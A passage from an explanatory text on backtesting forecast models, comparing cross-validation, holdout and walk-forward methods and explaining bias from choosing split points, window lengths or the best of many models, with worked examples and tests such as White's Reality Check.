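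### Series that passed a stationarity test

Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six methods, including last-block holdout and shuffled, blocked and modified cross-validation. They found that the theoretical objections to cross-validation had no practical consequences, and that cross-validation made the choice of model more robust. They recommended blocked cross-validation as the standard because it uses all the data and avoids most of the theoretical problems.

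*New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting* (Bergmeir, 2013), a thesis that reprints the paper, describes the design. The models were a linear autoregression, the lasso (a penalised linear regression), support vector regression and a small neural network, all forecasting one step ahead. The first 40 simulated series had 1,000 values each and depended on at most five lags. Other simulated series depended on 10 to 30 lags, too many for modified cross-validation. The study also used 29 real series, on subjects such as laser measurements, tunnel traffic and the oil industry.

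Those 29 were the real series that passed a test for stationarity. Bergmeir and Benítez dropped the rest because they expected both cross-validation and the forecasting models to do badly on them. Their results therefore support cross-validation for stationary series but provide little evidence about non-stationary ones. Bergmeir and Benítez also compared cross-validation only with tests on a single block, not with walk-forward validation.

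Bergmeir also describes a 1988 study in which Snijders compared blocked cross-validation with a holdout, using simple linear forecasts. Neither was clearly better, so Snijders recommended the holdout, which requires only one fit.

### Real series that change

The 2020 journal version of a study by Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič covers 174 real series from fields such as finance, energy and weather, each with at least 500 observations. Using a statistical test, the researchers classed 97 series as stationary and 77 as non-stationary, meaning that their statistical properties change over time. They used eleven methods to estimate the loss from the first 70 percent of each series, then measured the actual loss on the rest.

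Blocked cross-validation gave the best estimates on the stationary series. On the non-stationary series, repeated holdout did best, followed by blocked cross-validation. Repeated holdout used ten random origins, each with a training stretch equal to 60 percent of the data and a test on the next 10 percent. Its tests therefore all fell in the most recent 40 percent of the data, but they did not depend on a single split point. Repeated holdout beat the single holdout in both groups.

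Shuffled cross-validation did poorly in both groups, although Bergmeir and Benítez had found no problem with it on stationary series. Perhaps the models missed some predictable pattern in these series, which would make the models' errors autocorrelated, or perhaps some series changed in ways the stationarity test did not detect.

Most methods, including blocked cross-validation and the holdouts, tended to overestimate the error. Shuffled and modified cross-validation tended to underestimate it. So did walk-forward validation when it refitted the model after every observation, even though it never trained on later data. In step 3 of the design, the researchers fitted the final model once and then used it for the whole of the last 30 percent. Walk-forward validation probably underestimated that model's loss because its own model was always more up to date.

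These results are average rankings, and they hide a lot of variation between series. Blocked cross-validation was the best method most often across all 174 series. When the researchers fitted a decision tree to predict the best method from a series' characteristics, the tree split first on kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, rather than on stationarity. They offered the tree only as a description of these series.

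### Simulated series that change slowly

Schnaubelt measured the size of the errors, which rankings do not show, on simulated autoregressions in which the mean, the lag coefficients or the variance of the shocks changed over time. Each type of process had 1,000 simulated series of 10,000 observations, and the eight methods used the first 8,000 of each. The cross-validation and walk-forward methods each made ten splits, and the walk-forward models trained on at least 40 percent of the available data.

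The loss was the share of the variance the model failed to explain. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimates, multiplied by 100, for a linear regression on five lags. It omits blocked cross-validation with a gap of five rows, which gave almost the same results as blocked cross-validation without a gap. "Rolling origin" here means a growing training set tested on all later data, while "growing window" means testing only on the next block.

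| What changes | Last 10% | Last 30% | Shuffled | Blocked | Rolling origin | Rolling window | Growing window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Mean drifts at random | 0.980 | 1.644 | 2.302 | 0.972 | 1.349 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily | 0.119 | 0.088 | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Coefficients drift at random | 0.944 | 1.433 | 2.605 | 2.241 | 1.196 | 1.616 | 1.581 |
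| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 0.487 | 0.428 | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.339 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Variance of shocks falls | 0.111 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.043 |

The square root of each figure gives the typical error in a method's estimate of the actual loss. On the stable process, this error was 1.8 percentage points of variance for shuffled cross-validation and 1.9 for the growing window, a negligible difference. When the mean drifted, it was 15 points for shuffled cross-validation and a little under 10 for blocked cross-validation and the rolling window.

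When the mean drifted, much of shuffled cross-validation's error was bias. It underestimated the loss by 9.6 points on average, compared with 2.5 for blocked cross-validation and 0.8 for the growing window. The shuffled training data already contained each new level, as in the example of the wholesaler's competitor.

When the coefficients drifted at random, bias mattered much less. Shuffled cross-validation was still optimistic by 3.3 points, but every other method in the table had an average bias of less than half a point. Forecasting became easier in some replications and harder in others, so the errors in the estimates largely cancelled on average but stayed large in individual series. Holding out the last 10 percent gave the best estimates here because its test period was closest to the future.

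Cross-validation predicted future error best when the coefficients moved in cycles. In that case, older data resemble the future about as much as recent data do, so testing only on recent periods has little advantage.

It also did best when the variance of the shocks changed, but that result depends on the choice of loss. Schnaubelt's measure divides the squared errors by the variance of the outcomes, which largely removes the effect of a change in scale. In one simulation, the variance of the shocks fell by 99 percent over the series, so its average over the first 80 percent of the series was about 16 times its average over the last 20 percent. With plain squared error, any method that gave equal weight to old and recent periods would have greatly overestimated future error.

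The best method also depends on the model. On the stable process, the rolling window's mean squared error was nearly twice that of shuffled cross-validation for random forests, but only about 14 percent higher for linear regression. The forests needed more data to learn the pattern, so training them on only 40 percent of the data made them look worse than they would be in use.

The choice of method mattered less when the model only had to predict whether the next value would be higher or lower than the last. When the coefficients shrank steadily, for example, most methods had similar average ranks, although holding out the last 10 percent was clearly worse than the rest. A gradual change in the process can alter the size of many errors without changing whether the model gets the direction right.

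### Nearness in time and amount of data

Schnaubelt explains the results with an approximation for a regression on one lag whose coefficient, φ, changes over time. Leaving out a correction for uneven change within the training period, it is

R² ≈ φ(v)² − [φ(v) − φ(t)]² − [1 − φ(t)²]/n

where v is the test date, t is the middle of the training period and n is the number of training observations. The best R² anyone could achieve at the test date is φ(v)². The squared difference is the accuracy lost by fitting the model to a period when the coefficient was different, and the final fraction is the cost of estimating the coefficient from limited data.

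Suppose the coefficient in the sales rule fell steadily from 0.8 at the start of 2016 to 0.6 at the end of 2025, and kept falling at the same rate in 2026. The table shows the formula's results for three backtests and for the real forecast. Blocked cross-validation uses each of the ten years as a test period, the growing window uses 2021 to 2025, and the holdout uses only 2025.

| Test | Test months | Best possible R² | Lost to change | Lost to limited data | Expected R² |
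|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, ten folds | 120 | 0.493 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.48 |
| Growing window | 60 | 0.423 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.41 |
| Holdout of 2025 | 12 | 0.372 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.36 |
| Real forecast for 2026 | – | 0.348 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.33 |

All three backtests underestimate future error, mainly because sales were easier to predict in earlier years. Schnaubelt gives the same reason for the optimistic estimates in the simulation with steadily shrinking coefficients. Blocked cross-validation is the most optimistic because half its test years come from before 2021. It also understates how much outdated training data adds to the error, because it trains on years both before and after most of its test years.

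The holdout is closest on average, but it has only 12 test months, so any single result could be far off. If the coefficient had stayed at 0.8, all three backtests would have an expected R² of about 0.64, very close to the correct figure. Blocked cross-validation would then be the best choice because it has the most test data.

The best method depends on how much the process changes. In Schnaubelt's simulations with 10,000 observations, when the coefficients shrank by less than about 6 percent over the series, holding out the last 10 percent of the data did worse than the other methods, which gave similar results. Walk-forward methods did best when the coefficients shrank by about 6 to 18 percent, and that holdout did best when they shrank by more than 18 percent.

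The best method also depends on the length of the series. With a fixed decline of 10 percent, cross-validation did best below about 2,000 observations, and the holdout of the last 10 percent did best on the longest series, which had up to 50,000. More observations reduce noise and the error from estimating coefficients, but not the bias caused by the decline.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič found that series length made little difference to their rankings, but they tested only lengths from 100 to 900 observations. Their longer samples also covered more time, and so probably more change, while Schnaubelt kept the total change fixed.

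### Predicting which shares will beat the median

Schnaubelt also tested the methods on shares in the S&P 500 between 1990 and 2015. Each of the 1,000 replications used about five years of data for 250 companies. The models predicted whether a share's daily return would be above the median, using its past returns over periods of one to 240 days.

The rolling-origin method gave the best estimates of future error for all three kinds of model, and shuffled cross-validation gave the worst. The difference was largest for random forests, where estimates of classification error were typically off by 0.53 percentage points with the rolling origin and 1.04 with shuffled cross-validation. For logistic regression and the neural network, the two methods differed by less than 0.2 points.

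Half a point matters here because models for this kind of task are right only about 54 percent of the time. Shuffled cross-validation underestimated the random forest's error by 0.89 points on average, which would make a four-point advantage over guessing look more than a fifth larger. The rolling-origin method also underestimated it, by 0.17 points. Every method underestimated every model's error, possibly because the patterns in returns weakened over time, as they did in the simulation with shrinking coefficients.

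The 1,000 replications provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests would, because most of them overlap heavily. The data cover about 26 years, enough for only five separate five-year periods.

### Choosing among fifty models

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested how well ten methods pick a model. They used 3,111 series, mostly daily series from the M4 competition. For each series, every method chose among 50 versions of standard techniques such as linear regression, random forests and neural networks. They then compared the chosen model's error on the last 30 percent of the series with that of the model that turned out to be best.

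The methods picked the best model only 7 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a random choice. But the chosen model's root-mean-square error was typically only 0.28 percent above the best model's with blocked cross-validation or a growing window, and 0.58 percent with a single holdout. The paper describes these figures as both averages and medians. If they are medians, they don't reflect the much larger gaps that every method had on some series.

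Shuffled cross-validation had a typical loss of 0.32 percent, almost as low as the best methods, although Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič had found that it estimates error badly. The two findings are compatible because an error shared by all the models does not change their order. Suppose three models have true errors of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, and shuffled cross-validation estimates them at 8.1, 8.0 and 8.3. Every estimate is about a fifth too low, yet picking the second model instead of the first raises the true error by only 1 percent.

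Judging a backtest by whether it picks the single best of 50 models is also unfair. When several models are about equally good, which one performs best in the final period depends partly on luck, which no backtest can predict.

The typical loss was larger for shorter series. On the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, it was between 1.2 and 2.3 percent, and the single holdout was again the worst. Cerqueira and colleagues also tried dropping the first 40 percent of the walk-forward folds, which have the smallest training sets. On the short series, this left the typical loss at 1.39 percent when they chose models by average error, but reduced it from 1.44 to 1.30 percent when they chose by average rank across the folds.

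All 50 models used only past values of the series as inputs, so the results may not apply to models with a date or other inputs that identify neighbouring rows. In the icebreaker study, for example, shuffling favoured the wrong model. Shuffled cross-validation is a reasonable way to choose a model only when all the candidates benefit about equally from the leak.

### Newer models and other kinds of data

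*Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* tested ten neural-network designs on 11 datasets, training each network on many series at once. It compared a test on the latest part of every series with methods that also tested on series left out of training. In the main experiment, 30 percent of the series were new to the model in the final test. The loss was the mean absolute error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season.

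Splitting by time alone gave the most accurate estimates, which differed from the actual loss by 0.109 on average, compared with 0.120 to 0.141 for the other methods. But the models selected using this split did slightly worse, with an average loss of 0.883, compared with 0.858 for a single split that also separated the series. Nearly three quarters of that difference came from one weather dataset with only 21 series. Selection using the time split found the best design in 9 of 33 trials, compared with 12 for the split that also separated the series, which is also weak evidence of a difference.

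When every series was available for training, splitting by time gave the best estimates of the loss and led to the choice of models with the lowest average loss. Splitting by series is therefore useful mainly when the model must forecast new series, such as sales of newly launched products.

Some recent studies compare the methods' error estimates only with one another, not with later error. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) scored one tree-based model in four ways. With the full set of inputs, shuffled ten-fold cross-validation gave a normalised root-mean-square error of 11.02 percent, while a holdout, walk-forward validation with monthly refitting and cross-validation that kept whole days together gave between 11.61 and 11.69 percent. With only weather data as inputs, all four results were within 0.25 percentage points of each other. The larger gap with the full set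 is consistent with leakage, since neighbouring hours shared some of those inputs. However, the agreement between the other three methods does not show that they correctly estimated the following year's error.

*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) found that moving from a single split to walk-forward validation reversed the ranking of XGBoost and SARIMA, a seasonal autoregressive model, in forecasts of particulate air pollution. SARIMA was more accurate at every horizon in the walk-forward test, but this comparison alone cannot show which ranking would hold in later data.

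Oliveira's *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data* found that both cross-validation and tests on later data gave useful estimates of error for measurements taken at many places over time. Using blocks of data seemed to make the cross-validation estimates less optimistic. The accuracy of the tests on later data could depend heavily on the size of the test set.

The comparisons of shuffled, blocked and walk-forward methods on single series used conventional regression methods and small neural networks, mostly to forecast one step ahead. These comparisons do not show which method works best for large neural networks or pretrained models, for forecasts of a full range of outcomes, or for forecasts made a year ahead. The real series in the two studies by Cerqueira and colleagues had at least 500 observations, while the wholesaler has 120. Schnaubelt's simulations suggest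 that blocked cross-validation would do well on a series this short if it changes only mildly, but the shortest simulated series had 250 observations.

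## How the choice of test period changes the result

Even if an analyst fixes the test period before seeing any results, it may include unusual months. Choosing the period afterwards also introduces selection bias, because the analyst then reports a period that the model forecast well.

### An honest choice can still mislead

Suppose model A has an average absolute error of 4 units in calm months and 12 in turbulent ones, while model B has errors of 5 and 8. If a share p of the test months is turbulent, their average errors are

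A: 4 + 8p

B: 5 + 3p

The two errors are equal at p = 0.2, so B has the lower error whenever more than 20 percent of the test months are turbulent. In a 24-month test, a single month can reverse the ranking, because A has the lower error with four turbulent months (5.33 against 5.50 for B) and B has the lower error with five (5.63 against 5.67 for A).

If 10 percent of months are turbulent in the long run, A is the better choice, with an average error of 4.8 against 5.3 for B. If turbulent months occurred independently, 8.5 percent of 24-month test periods would contain five or more of them, enough to favour B. But turbulence tends to come in spells. With one 12-month spell every ten years, 22.5 percent of test periods would favour B. Another 71 percent would contain no turbulent months, so they couldn't be used to measure either model's error in those conditions.

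More frequent data do not solve this problem. Two years of daily sales contain about 730 observations but cover at most one or two turbulent periods.

### When the benchmark has a bad period

Many studies report accuracy relative to a benchmark. A common score is the out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the benchmark's. It rises if the model does better, but also if the benchmark does worse.

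Suppose the wholesaler's benchmark is the constant forecast of 200. Before the competitor opens, the benchmark's expected squared error is 100 and the naive forecast's is 40, which gives the naive forecast an R² of 0.60. After the competitor opens, the benchmark's error rises to 1,000 while the naive forecast's stays at 40, so the naive forecast's R² rises to 0.96. Even a poor method's R² would rise from 0.10 to 0.91 if its squared error were 90 in both periods.

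The methods rank the same within each period, since their errors are all divided by the same number. But a reader who compared scores between the two periods would wrongly conclude that forecasting had improved. Reporting the absolute errors, or adding a second benchmark that adapts to the new level, would prevent this mistake.

### Searching for a good split point

A significance test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. If an analyst runs m independent tests and reports the best one, the chance of at least one false positive is

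1 − 0.95^m

If independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 14 percent for three tests and 40 percent for ten. With 120 months of sales, an analyst could place the split point anywhere from month 12 to month 108, which gives 97 possible tests. If they were independent, at least one false positive would be almost certain.

Results from different split points are far from independent, because the test periods overlap. Moving the split from month 60 to month 61 removes only one of the 60 test months. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) calculated how often a search over split points finds a false improvement. They compared a benchmark regression with one that added a useless predictor, fitting both on a growing window. Searching all splits between 10 and 90 percent of the sample gave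 a false positive 15 percent of the time, about the same as three independent tests. With five useless predictors, the rate was nearly 22 percent. In their 2011 draft, they describe the search as more than tripling the rejection rate of conventional tests.

Researchers can search across splits without intending to. Hansen and Timmermann point out that even if each researcher tries only one split, the research community may have tried many, and earlier results can influence which split the next researcher uses.

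Short test periods are the most prone to false positives from searching over split points. Searching only the splits between 80 and 90 percent of the sample gives a false positive more than 10 percent of the time. This is partly because late test periods overlap less. Splits at 10 and 20 percent share 89 percent of the longer test period, while splits at 80 and 90 percent share only half of it, so the late splits behave more like separate tests.

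Long test periods are also better at detecting a real improvement. In Hansen and Timmermann's calculations, the strength of the signal is proportional to the square root of the share of the sample used for testing, so it is three times as strong when testing on 90 percent of the data as on 10 percent. A predictor that appears useful only in a short test at the end of the sample is more likely to have done well by chance than one that also does well in a long test.

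This argument for an early split applies to testing whether a predictor is useful at all, and it assumes that the predictor's relationship to the outcome is stable. It does not make an early split the best way to estimate the deployed model's error, because the early training sets are so small.

### A test that allows for the search

Hansen and Timmermann's test takes the search into account:

1. Calculate the p-value of the usual test at every split point in a chosen range, such as 10 to 90 percent of the sample.
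2. Take the smallest of these p-values.
3. Simulate many samples in which the extra predictors are useless, and find the smallest p-value in each.
4. Reject equal accuracy only if the real minimum is lower than all but 5 percent of the simulated ones.

For the result to be significant at the 5 percent level, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3 percent with one extra predictor and below 1.1 percent with two. Dividing 5 percent by the number of splits would be far too strict because it ignores the overlap between splits. For the 97 splits of the sales series, it would require a p-value below about 0.05 percent.

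The test compares p-values because the underlying statistic behaves differently at each split. In the simplest case, the benchmark always forecasts zero and its rival forecasts the average of all earlier observations. The statistic T adds up the benchmark's squared errors minus the rival's over the test period, and divides the total by the variance of the shocks. If the true mean is zero, then in a large sample T behaves like

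√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + log ρ

where ρ is the share of the sample before the split, and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The term log ρ is negative, and represents the cost of estimating a mean that is really zero. It is −2.3 for a split at 10 percent and −0.1 for a split at 90 percent. The largest value of T would therefore depend on how its centre and spread vary with the split, as well as on the evidence at each one.

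The same formula gives a critical value of −0.24 for two extra predictors and a split at 10 percent. Because this value is negative, the result can be significant, indicating that the predictors contain useful information, even if the larger model's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the benchmark's.

Hansen and Timmermann applied the test to monthly US inflation from 1960 to 2007. The benchmark used the previous two months' inflation, and the larger model added four factors that summarised 131 economic variables. When the test period began in the mid-1970s, the factors did not help. When it began after 1979, the year the Federal Reserve changed its monetary policy, the p-value was often below 10 percent and fell as low as about 2 percent. A researcher who started the test period in the 1980s could have reported a significant improvement, but the result was not significant at the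 5 percent level after adjusting for the search over start dates.

### The length of the training window

Analysts who use a rolling window must also choose its length. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list studies of monthly exchange rates that used windows of 93, 120 and 216 observations. If the first forecast comes as soon as the window is full, a longer window makes the test period start later.

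In simulations with 200 observations, trying every window length from 30 to 170 gave false positives 17.5 to 25.3 percent of the time, depending on the type of test. Trying only five lengths gave them 13 to 15 percent of the time.

Using only one window length avoids searching across several, but it can miss a real relationship. In one simulation, a predictor was useful for the first 80 observations and useless after that. A test with a 40-observation window detected the relationship 90 percent of the time. With an 80-observation window, the test period began just as the relationship ended, and the test detected it 23 percent of the time.

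Rossi and Inoue therefore calculate the test statistic for every window length in a range and take either the largest value or the average. They use critical values that account for trying many lengths. The version that uses the largest value detected the short-lived predictor 94 percent of the time.

They used both versions to compare two economic models of exchange rates with a random walk, which forecasts no change, on monthly data from 1973 to 2008. One model used the difference in interest rates between two countries, and the other used differences in inflation and in output relative to its trend. The table shows the number of countries in which each model was significantly better than the random walk at the 5 percent level.

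| Model | 120-month window only | Largest value over all windows | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Inflation and output | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Rossi and Inoue conclude that the evidence for the economic models is stronger than the 120-month window suggests. But the low counts for the average show that the advantage depends on the window length. The advantage tended to appear with short windows, which they attribute to relationships that change over time. A significant result also does not guarantee a lower squared error, because their test checks whether a model adds information to the random walk.

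Rossi and Inoue's critical values may be too low when the predictor changes slowly. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, simulated a useless predictor that changed as slowly as the ratio of dividends to share prices. With 1,200 observations, Rossi and Inoue's tests at the 5 percent level gave a false positive 13 percent of the time when based on the largest value and 10 percent when based on the average. Interest-rate differences also tend to change slowly, so some of the exchange-rate results may be weaker than they look.

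### Accuracy that changes during the test

Model A is better in calm months, and model B is much better in turbulent ones. If exactly 20 percent of the test months are turbulent, the two models have the same average error, and the Diebold–Mariano test would show no difference between them, however long the test period.

The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi introduced in 2010, looks for differences of this kind. The analyst averages the loss differentials over a block of m consecutive test months and moves the block forward one month at a time. For each block, the statistic is

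F = √m × (mean loss differential in the block) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the loss differentials over the whole test period, adjusted for autocorrelation. With 60 monthly forecasts and blocks of 18 months, this gives 43 values of F. A plot of them shows when each forecast was ahead.

The analyst tests the hypothesis that the two forecasts were equally accurate throughout, and rejects it if any value of F is too far from zero. Checking many values raises the chance of a false rejection, so the critical value is higher than the usual 1.96. At the 5 percent level, it is about 3 when each block covers 30 percent of the test period.

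With a high critical value and short blocks, the test can detect only large or long-lasting differences. If turbulent months were scattered evenly through the test period, the average difference in every block would be near zero. A significant result shows only that one forecast was better at some point, so the analyst still has to judge whether the conditions at that time will return.

Rossi and Inoue note that the fluctuation test takes the length of the training window as given. Their own test covers many window lengths but does not show when one model forecast better than another.

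### The dispute over predicting share returns

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. Economists have proposed dozens of variables for predicting it, and tests of these variables often give different results because they cover different years.

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best-known predictors on the same US data, which ran to 2005 and for some variables went back to 1872. Their benchmark forecast was the average premium up to the forecast origin. They called any choice of test period "necessarily ad-hoc in the end" and used several. The table shows by how many percentage points each predictor reduced the root-mean-square error of annual forecasts compared with the benchmark. A negative number means the predictor did worse.

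| Predictor | Forecasts start 20 years after the data begin | Forecasts start in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of equity in new issues of securities | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Book value relative to market value | −0.01 | −0.77 |
| Earnings relative to share prices | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Dividend yield | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| Variance of daily share returns | −2.33 | 0.01 |

One crisis can change how predictors rank. The variance of daily returns predicted extremely badly from 1930 to 1933, during the Great Depression, and was by far the worst of the five predictors in the longer test. In the test that began in 1965, it ranked ahead of both the dividend yield and the book-to-market ratio.

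By contrast, the recession of 1973–75, which followed the rise in oil prices, improved the results of several other predictors. The ratio of dividends to prices performed best from 1937 to 1984, but more than half of its gain over the benchmark came from the recession. The equity share in new issues was the only predictor that a forecaster could have used at the time that was significantly better than the benchmark in the annual tests, and Welch and Goyal attribute this to the same few years.

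Welch and Goyal concluded that most of the models were unstable and would not have helped an investor. In an earlier working paper, they had gone further and said that none of the variables would have helped.

Cochrane replied that tests on held-out data are less likely than full-sample tests to detect a real relationship. Campbell and Thompson made the same point, and also argued that forecasts improve if investors rule out implausible ones, such as a negative premium.

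Welch and Goyal accept that a full-sample test is more powerful if the model is stable, but they use the later forecasts to check whether it is. Their stronger argument is that low power would produce a different pattern. If the only problem were too little data to estimate the coefficients, forecasts would be poor at first and improve as data accumulated. Instead, the models did well early and badly late. Over the last 30 years of the data, the dividend-price ratio had an out-of-sample R² of −15 percent.

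To avoid relying on a single test period, Kolev and Karapandza tested 21 predictors on monthly data up to 2010, using every split date from 5 to 95 percent of the way through each sample. They plotted the p-value and the out-of-sample R² against the split date, and used the mean and the maximum of the test statistics over all splits as two overall tests. To find the critical values, they generated 9,999 artificial samples in which returns were unpredictable but the predictor changed as slowly as the real one.

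Useful predictors were hard to find for almost any start date between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. Over all dates together, four predictors were significant at the 5 percent level on at least one of the two tests. One was the dividend yield, with p-values of 2.0 percent for the mean and 1.3 percent for the maximum. Hansen and Timmermann's test supports this result. The dividend yield's smallest p-value was below 0.1 percent, low enough to remain significant after adjusting for the search across start dates. The gap between the yields on riskier and safer corporate bonds had a smallest p-value of 3.4 percent, which was not significant even at the 10 percent level after the same adjustment.

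Kolev and Karapandza present their findings as evidence against Welch and Goyal, but the two studies partly address different questions. Kolev and Karapandza's test checks whether the predictor contains any information, so it corrects for the noise from estimating an extra coefficient. An investor's forecasts would still contain that noise. In Kolev and Karapandza's plots, the dividend-price ratio's out-of-sample R² was negative for most start dates, although the ratio was significant on the mean test.

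Later data have mostly supported the sceptics. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) retested the original 17 variables and 29 newer ones on data up to 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even on the full sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. A few still did reasonably well.

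A longer sample can greatly change the result for an individual variable. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version with data to 2020, list each predictor's coefficient in the first and second halves of its sample. For the equity share in new issues, the one success of the original annual tests, the coefficient was about −8 in the first half. In the second half it was 2.0 in one annual test and −0.15 in the other, and the out-of-sample R² was negative in both tests. By contrast, a measure of companies' accounting accruals kept the same sign in both halves and had an out-of-sample R² of 12 to 17 percent. That is large for annual returns, but researchers proposed the variable in 2008, so some of the test data were already available when they chose it.

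### Reporting subperiods and the whole path

A single average hides the differences that caused the dispute over share returns. For models A and B, a 24-month test with five turbulent months would look like this:

| Conditions | Months | Average error of A | Average error of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 19 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Turbulent | 5 | 12.00 | 8.00 |
| All | 24 | 5.67 | 5.63 |

The models look equally good in the last row. The rows above it show when to use each one, and the month counts show how little evidence there is about turbulence. A business that expects 30 percent of future months to be turbulent can calculate its own averages, 6.4 for A and 5.9 for B.

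Subperiods are best defined by outside information, such as the official dates of recessions. An analyst who chooses them after looking at the errors is conducting another search, and will nearly always find a subperiod that favours the preferred model.

The cumulative loss differential shows the result for every start date at once. For each test month t, the analyst adds up all the loss differentials so far:

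D(t) = d(1) + d(2) + … + d(t)

With d equal to A's error minus B's, the line rises when B is more accurate and falls when A is. In the example, it falls by 1 in each calm month and rises by 4 in each turbulent month, ending at +1. The result for a test that runs from month 13 to month 24 is D(24) minus D(12). Welch and Goyal plot squared errors this way and note that moving the zero line up or down shows the effect of a different start date. This works as long as the forecasts do not depend on when the test starts, so the plot cannot show the effect of dropping early training data, which would change the forecasts.

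The shape of the line matters as well as its final height. Welch and Goyal would trust a predictor more if its line rose fairly steadily, did not owe its rise to one short or unusual period, and was still rising in recent decades. A line that jumps once and then stays flat can end as high as one that rises throughout, but its gain comes from a single episode.

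## Picking the best of many models on one test period

An analyst who fixes the test period in advance can still get an optimistic result by trying many models on it and reporting the best one. The winner is usually a good model that was also lucky in those months, and the luck will not carry over to the next period.

### How large the bias is

Suppose N models have the same true expected loss, and their backtest estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s. The chance that no estimate is more than x standard deviations too low is Φ(x)^N, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For 20 models, this chance is one half at x = 1.82. On average, the lowest of 20 estimates is too low by about 1.87s, and the lowest of 100 by about 2.51s.

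Models tested on the same months share much of their estimation error, which reduces the bias. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part common to all the models, with variance ρs², and a part specific to that model, with variance (1 − ρ)s². The common part does not affect which model is picked, so the bias for 20 models is 1.87 × s × √(1 − ρ). The table shows the bias as a percentage of the mean loss when s is 5 percent of the mean loss.

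| Models tried | Multiple of s | Bias, independent errors | Bias, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2% | 7.2% |

Most of the bias comes from the first few models. Going from one model to 20 adds more than going from 20 to 1,000.

Suppose the wholesaler tests 20 methods on the last 24 months of sales, and each has a true expected squared error of 40. If the difference between any two estimates has a standard deviation of 3.3, as it did for the naive forecast and the true rule, the lowest of the 20 estimates will average 35.6. That is lower than 36, the expected squared error of a forecaster who knows the true rule.

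The bias is smaller if one model is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has little effect on which model wins. A longer test period also reduces the bias, but halving it takes four times as many independent test months.

### Searches that nobody counts

A neural network's error on the test period goes up and down during training. An analyst who trains for 50 passes and keeps the version with the lowest test error has picked the best of 50 models, although their errors are highly correlated. Tuning a setting by its test score has the same effect, as does dropping a dataset on which the new model did badly.

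White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares searching many models for the best one to a newsletter scam. Each week, the sender predicts a rise in the stock market to half the recipients and a fall to the other half, then writes the next week only to those who got the correct prediction. If the sender starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will have seen ten correct predictions in a row after ten weeks.

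Inoue and Kilian (2002) note in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that researchers can search over models collectively, as they can over split points, when several of them try different predictors and only the significant results get published. The number of models tried therefore includes other researchers' unpublished failures, which are hard to count.

Deep-learning research on long-term forecasting is especially prone to this problem. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) write in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* that researchers compete on fixed datasets at the same horizons, commonly 96, 192, 336 and 720 time steps, and judge success by small reductions in average error. Each new paper adds to the number of models tried on the same test periods.

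### Resampling the test period in blocks

To correct for a search, the analyst needs to know how good the best of N useless models would look by luck. The normal formula above is too simple for this, because real loss differentials are correlated over time and between models to varying degrees. The block bootstrap estimates the role of luck by building artificial test periods out of the real one. White uses a version by Politis and Romano, which works like this for a 24-month test:

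1. Draw one of the 24 months at random.
2. With probability q, draw another month at random. Otherwise take the month that follows the last one drawn, returning to the start of the test period after month 24.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 24 months.
4. Average each model's loss differentials over those months.
5. Repeat all of this 500 or 1,000 times.

The average block is 1/q months long, so q = 0.25 gives blocks that average four months. Drawing months one at a time would destroy the autocorrelation and make the averages look too precise. Every model uses the same drawn months, which preserves the correlation between models.

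A resampled test period can contain only months that really occurred, so if the original 24 months had no recession, no resampled period will have one. With blocks of four months, each resampled period also has only about six blocks, so the estimate is rough.

### White's Reality Check

White's test has the null hypothesis that even the best of the models has no lower expected loss than a benchmark. Let d(k) be the benchmark's loss minus model k's loss, averaged over the n test months. The steps are:

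1. Calculate V, the largest value of √n × d(k) over all the models tried.
2. In each resampled test period, calculate the new average d*(k) for each model.
3. Record V*, the largest value of √n × [d*(k) − d(k)].
4. The p-value is the share of resampled periods in which V* exceeds V.

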